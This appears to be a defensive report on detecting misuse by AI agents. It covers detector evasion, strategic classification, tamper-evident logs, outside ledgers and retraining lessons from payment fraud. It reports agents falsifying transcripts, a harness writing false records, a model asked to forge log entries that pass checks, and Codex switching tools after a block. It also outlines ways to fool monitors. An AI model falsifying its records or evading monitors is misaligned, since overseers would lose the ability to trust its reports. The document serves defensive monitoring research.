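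A company can measure the false-positive rate on its own agents fairly easily by running a detector without letting it block anything. Nearly all the runs will be benign, so counting every alarm as false would hardly change the estimated rate. With 100,000 runs a day, the company would collect more than the 3,500 benign runs mentioned above within an hour, although it would need several weeks to cover month-end reports, software updates and other occasional work. Measuring recall is harder because it requires examples of malicious runs, and the company may have only those that its red team stages.

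## What happens when the monitored party adapts

The attacks in ANT and RAS-Eval did not change in response to the detectors. Outside a test, someone who directs malicious agents can see which attempts fail and change the agents' behaviour so that a detector classifies malicious activity as benign. This is called evasion. An agent can also adapt within a single run, sometimes without ill intent, as Codex did when it switched download tools after a block.

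### Four kinds of evasion

An attacker can make malicious activity resemble normal work. *Whetstones* (2026) tested detectors against an adaptive malicious agent, and one detected none of the malicious activity once the agent imitated benign activity.

Attackers can also spread activity across time or accounts, so that nothing the detector evaluates looks serious by itself. The defender can respond by evaluating activity over longer periods or linking related accounts, but more false alerts about benign agents also accumulate over a longer period.

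If a detector keeps learning from recent activity, misuse that grows slowly enough may shift its baseline until it classifies the misuse as normal.

An attacker can also corrupt a data stream or avoid it. OpenAI's agents, for example, falsified at least 96 transcripts. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no record of the prompts with a model provider. A better classifier might help against imitation, but not when the evidence is missing from its inputs.

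### Changing behaviour at a cost

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats detection as a game between a spam filter and a spammer. The filter adds up log likelihood ratios, as in the payment-fraud example, and flags a message if the total exceeds a threshold. Each change to the message lowers the total but costs the spammer something, perhaps because the message sells less well. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the spammer would gain by getting the message through.

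A filter that knows this can work backwards. For each message x′ that arrives, it considers every spam message x that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. The filter then applies Bayes' rule as usual.

One experiment tested a spam filter designed to anticipate a spammer's changes, using 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before a simulated spammer altered them and all 481 afterwards. The filter that anticipated the changes missed 93 and flagged no legitimate messages. It missed 164 when the simulated spammer could make a different set of changes.

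This recovery added no false alarms because the filter had been given the spammer's costs and the spammer made exactly the changes the filter predicted. A company rarely knows so much about an attacker. The advantage also faded over repeated rounds. Changes that helped the spammer in one round became suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they later became useful again. In one scenario, the filter's results kept alternating between two levels.

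*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a "Jury" that publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" who sees it and may change their features in response. The Jury wants to classify people by their original features. The Contestant receives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus a penalty for changing features, so a change is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 2.

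The paper gives the example of a school that has noticed that children from homes with many books do well. Suppose children from homes with at least 100 books deserve a place, and any family would buy up to 50 more books to get one. If the school requires 100 books, it will admit children from homes that started with only 50. If it requires 150, it will admit only children from homes that started with at least 100.

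The researchers proved that the Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each set of features has its own cost, however the Contestant reached it. For costs in general, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) gives a case where, even with simple costs, a learnable problem stops being learnable once people can respond to the classifier.

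Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 online reviews, half of them spam. They estimated by hand how much a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a message. Removing a link, for instance, can defeat the purpose of the spam, while changing its length barely matters. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier once the simulation included even a little gaming by spammers, and it was still more accurate when the estimates were partly wrong.

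An agent that steals data has to get the data out somehow, but it can often change a file name without affecting the theft. A detector should therefore give more weight to features that an agent can't change without giving up its goal. Keeping the features secret is weaker protection because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, details can leak and outsiders can learn a lot from which attempts succeed.

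### The price in false alarms

Suppose a detector flags every run that scores above 3. If the scores of benign runs follow a standard normal distribution, it flags 0.135% of them. If malicious scores have the same spread around an average of 4, its recall is 84%. If attackers then lower their scores by one unit, recall drops to 50%. Restoring it to 84% requires lowering the threshold to 2, which flags 2.28% of benign runs, about 17 times as many as before.

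The table applies these rates to 100,000 daily runs, 100 of them malicious.

| Situation | Recall | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before evasion, threshold 3 | 84% | 84 | 135 | 38% |
| After evasion, threshold 3 | 50% | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| After evasion, threshold 2.5 | 69% | 69 | 620 | 10% |
| After evasion, threshold 2 | 84% | 84 | 2,273 | 3.6% |

The factor of 17 depends on the shape of the distribution. If the share of benign runs above a threshold fell to a third with each extra unit, the same change would only triple the false alarms. But false alarms increase whenever some benign runs score between the old threshold and the new one.

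*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves that, under a simple cost model, the best linear classifier against gaming is the best ordinary linear classifier with its threshold shifted.

This protection burdens honest people. In the school example, a family with 100 books has to buy 50 more to get the place its child already deserved. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) proved that, under certain assumptions about how hard it is to adapt, making a classifier more accurate against gaming than the best ordinary one must increase the average burden on people who deserve acceptance. For agents, that burden could be extra approval requests or a ban on useful tools. Honest users who don't adapt get more false alarms. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against the burden on honest people, which may mean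 accepting a threshold such as 2.5.

### When another stream helps

A second stream can help here if attackers can't lower both scores, but the benefit depends on how the company combines the detectors. The earlier network and tool-log detectors each have 85% recall and a false-positive rate of about 1.06%, and their errors are independent. The table shows the results for the same 100,000 daily runs if attackers learn to evade one detector completely.

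| Rule | Recall without evasion | Recall after evasion of one detector | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must fire | 72% | 0% | about 11 |
| Either is enough | 98% | 85% | about 2,100 |

Requiring two detectors to agree lets an attacker escape by fooling either one. A two-out-of-three vote is a compromise. With the earlier figure of 80% recall for each detector, evading one would reduce the vote's recall from about 90% to 64%.

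The streams must also be hard to alter together. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, calls the tools and usually writes the log. They made the harness report failed software tests as passed, both in its own log and to the model, so a separate record of the model's traffic contained the same false result. A third record, of the exit codes that show whether each process succeeded, exposed the false reports in all 11 runs where a test had failed and raised no alarm in 14 runs where the harness reported accurately.

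Combining two detectors doesn't help with attacks that both miss, even if nobody tampers with anything. Several network detectors missed all malicious coding, and Zavrak's tool-call detector caught only about a third of attacks that changed just the arguments.

### Records outside the agent's reach

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three had an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, but that same software wrote it. The other 13 had no such log. The researchers used a language model to assess the source code, and a second company's model gave the same result for 15 of the 16. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly reports that most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

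One common remedy adds a hash chain to an append-only log. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later change breaks the chain. This protects entries after they are written but does not make them true. Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records in 28 runs, omitting a model reply in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The hash chain passed verification every time, but a ledger kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsehoods. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

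*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that signing an agent's log cannot show that the log is complete. The proof compares a history in which the agent sends two authorised emails with one in which it also sends a forbidden third email and leaves it out of the log. The signed log is identical in both, so an auditor who reads only that log cannot tell them apart. The auditor also needs a record from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the gateway that all outgoing email must pass through.

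The ledger in *Hearsay* works on this principle. One program sits between the harness and the model and copies every request and reply, while another records the processes started and files changed. In the strictest test, network traffic could leave only through the recording program, and in 84 runs no attempted outside connection succeeded. The ledger needed slightly more storage than the logs it was used to check, and nearly three times as much as the logs in the form the researchers used.

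An operator could still alter a ledger it controls, so copies held by the model provider are useful too. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses provider records to trace unknown agents. A defender puts secret markers in material the agent will read, then asks the provider to search its logs for them. An operator who tries to remove the markers risks damaging text the agent needs for its task. The method does not cover agents whose operators run their own models.

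According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations that deploy agents protect their logs and set up alerts on audit data.

### What a missing record means

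If a monitoring stream suddenly stops, an attacker may have disabled it, or it may have failed because of an ordinary fault. An outside ledger showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left tool calls out of 19 of 28 records in one set of runs. Its software had rejected some of the model's replies without logging the replies or the rejections. Of 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

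Treating every gap in an agent's log as an attack would raise many false alarms, but ignoring gaps would give attackers an easy way to hide. Zhao suggests a middle course, using an invented example. A mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao labels that email "undecidable" and names the record that would show which of these happened.

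This works for an audit, but a monitor may have to decide before that record is available. The monitor could pause risky actions while a required stream is missing and let harmless ones continue. Neither Zhao nor Dai and colleagues measured how often a gap in a company's logs is caused by an attack.

### Comparing two accounts of the same run

Dai and colleagues looked for false records by comparing the harness's log with the ledger. Entries found only in the ledger were omissions from the log, and entries found only in the log were inventions or rewrites.

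The rules for the strictest test were fixed before the records were collected. The two checks found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of 84 unaltered records, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3.5%. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the same 84 records because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. A team looking for attackers would still have had to investigate those 15 records.

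In an earlier test, the checks flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when they used only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. After the researchers read the records and added more exceptions, the checks flagged one.

Language models that read only the log did much worse. Two of the three models recognised 49% of altered records. The third recognised 85%, but also flagged 42% of unaltered records as altered. A majority of three human readers recognised 37%. Using a model to audit an agent from the agent's own log is therefore a poor substitute for keeping a second record.

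The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass. The original check missed 35 of 100. After a one-line repair, the stricter check caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but it raised false alarms on two of 21 unaltered records from one coding agent, where the original had raised none.

The runs lasted at most seven minutes and covered only five harnesses and 14 tasks. Longer runs may contain more legitimate differences between the two accounts. The comparison also does not classify the activity as benign or malicious, because a log can accurately describe a malicious run.

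### Retraining: lessons from payment fraud

Banks have dealt with adapting opponents for decades. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) reports that fraudsters sometimes retry old methods to see whether the detector still catches them, which resembles the cycle in the spam game. A detector trained only on recent cases can therefore become vulnerable to old attacks again. One design in *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) trains several classifiers on overlapping periods and combines their results, so that new data does not replace all the old data at once.

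Retraining a detector often starts late. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) observes that banks mostly notice a change in behaviour when their detector's errors increase, and proposes measuring changes in the transactions directly. This wouldn't show whether an attack caused the change. A fraudster's methods tend to change gradually, while an update to a shopping platform can change everyone's behaviour overnight. A company that runs agents has an advantage because it can check whether a sudden change coincides with a software update.

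Retraining data may contain evasion. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that fraudsters would find it very hard to influence a bank's model this way, because the bank processes so many transactions. That argument is less reassuring for agents. TraceAegis learned each agent's normal workflow from about 1,300 benign runs, and a few bad runs could make up a noticeable share of such a profile.

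A company could limit the risk by having people review a sample of runs before the detector learns from them. It could also keep an older version running alongside the new one and investigate runs that only the older version flags. Before switching versions, it could test the new one on a fixed set of past attacks. These controls follow from the fraud literature, but the studies cited here do not test them on agents.

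The long-run results of retraining in banking are hard to judge. Lunghi and colleagues report that global losses from payment fraud rose from $9.84 billion in 2011 to $32.39 billion in 2020, but electronic payments also grew over that period, so the figures don't show that detectors got worse. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* notes that researchers know little about how fraudsters respond to detectors. Banks' experience therefore supports continual retraining but doesn't show how much recall it preserves.

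### Tests against opponents that adapt

A company can look for weaknesses in its detector by having a red team adapt its attacks to each new version, then adding those attacks to the training data. Lunghi and colleagues warn that this training usually protects only against the types of attack it includes, and can make the detector less accurate when nobody is attacking.

The test therefore needs attacks that the detector has not seen. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes an attempt to detect people secretly training AI models on shared computers. It ran five rounds, produced 20 families of evasion, and tested the detector on new families as well as those from earlier rounds. The final detector also used physical signals that the opponent could not suppress without stopping the training, which is the kind of feature the theory recommends.

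A detector can maintain its recall by flagging more of everything, so recall alone can make a test against an adaptive agent look better than it is. In one round of *Whetstones*, the defence detected 94% of the malicious agent's events but also flagged 52% of benign activity. A company that runs its own test should therefore measure the false-positive rate on fresh benign work after every round. By the third round of *Whetstones*, timing had become the most useful signal, but all three rounds involved the same adaptive agent, and a different one might have left other signals.
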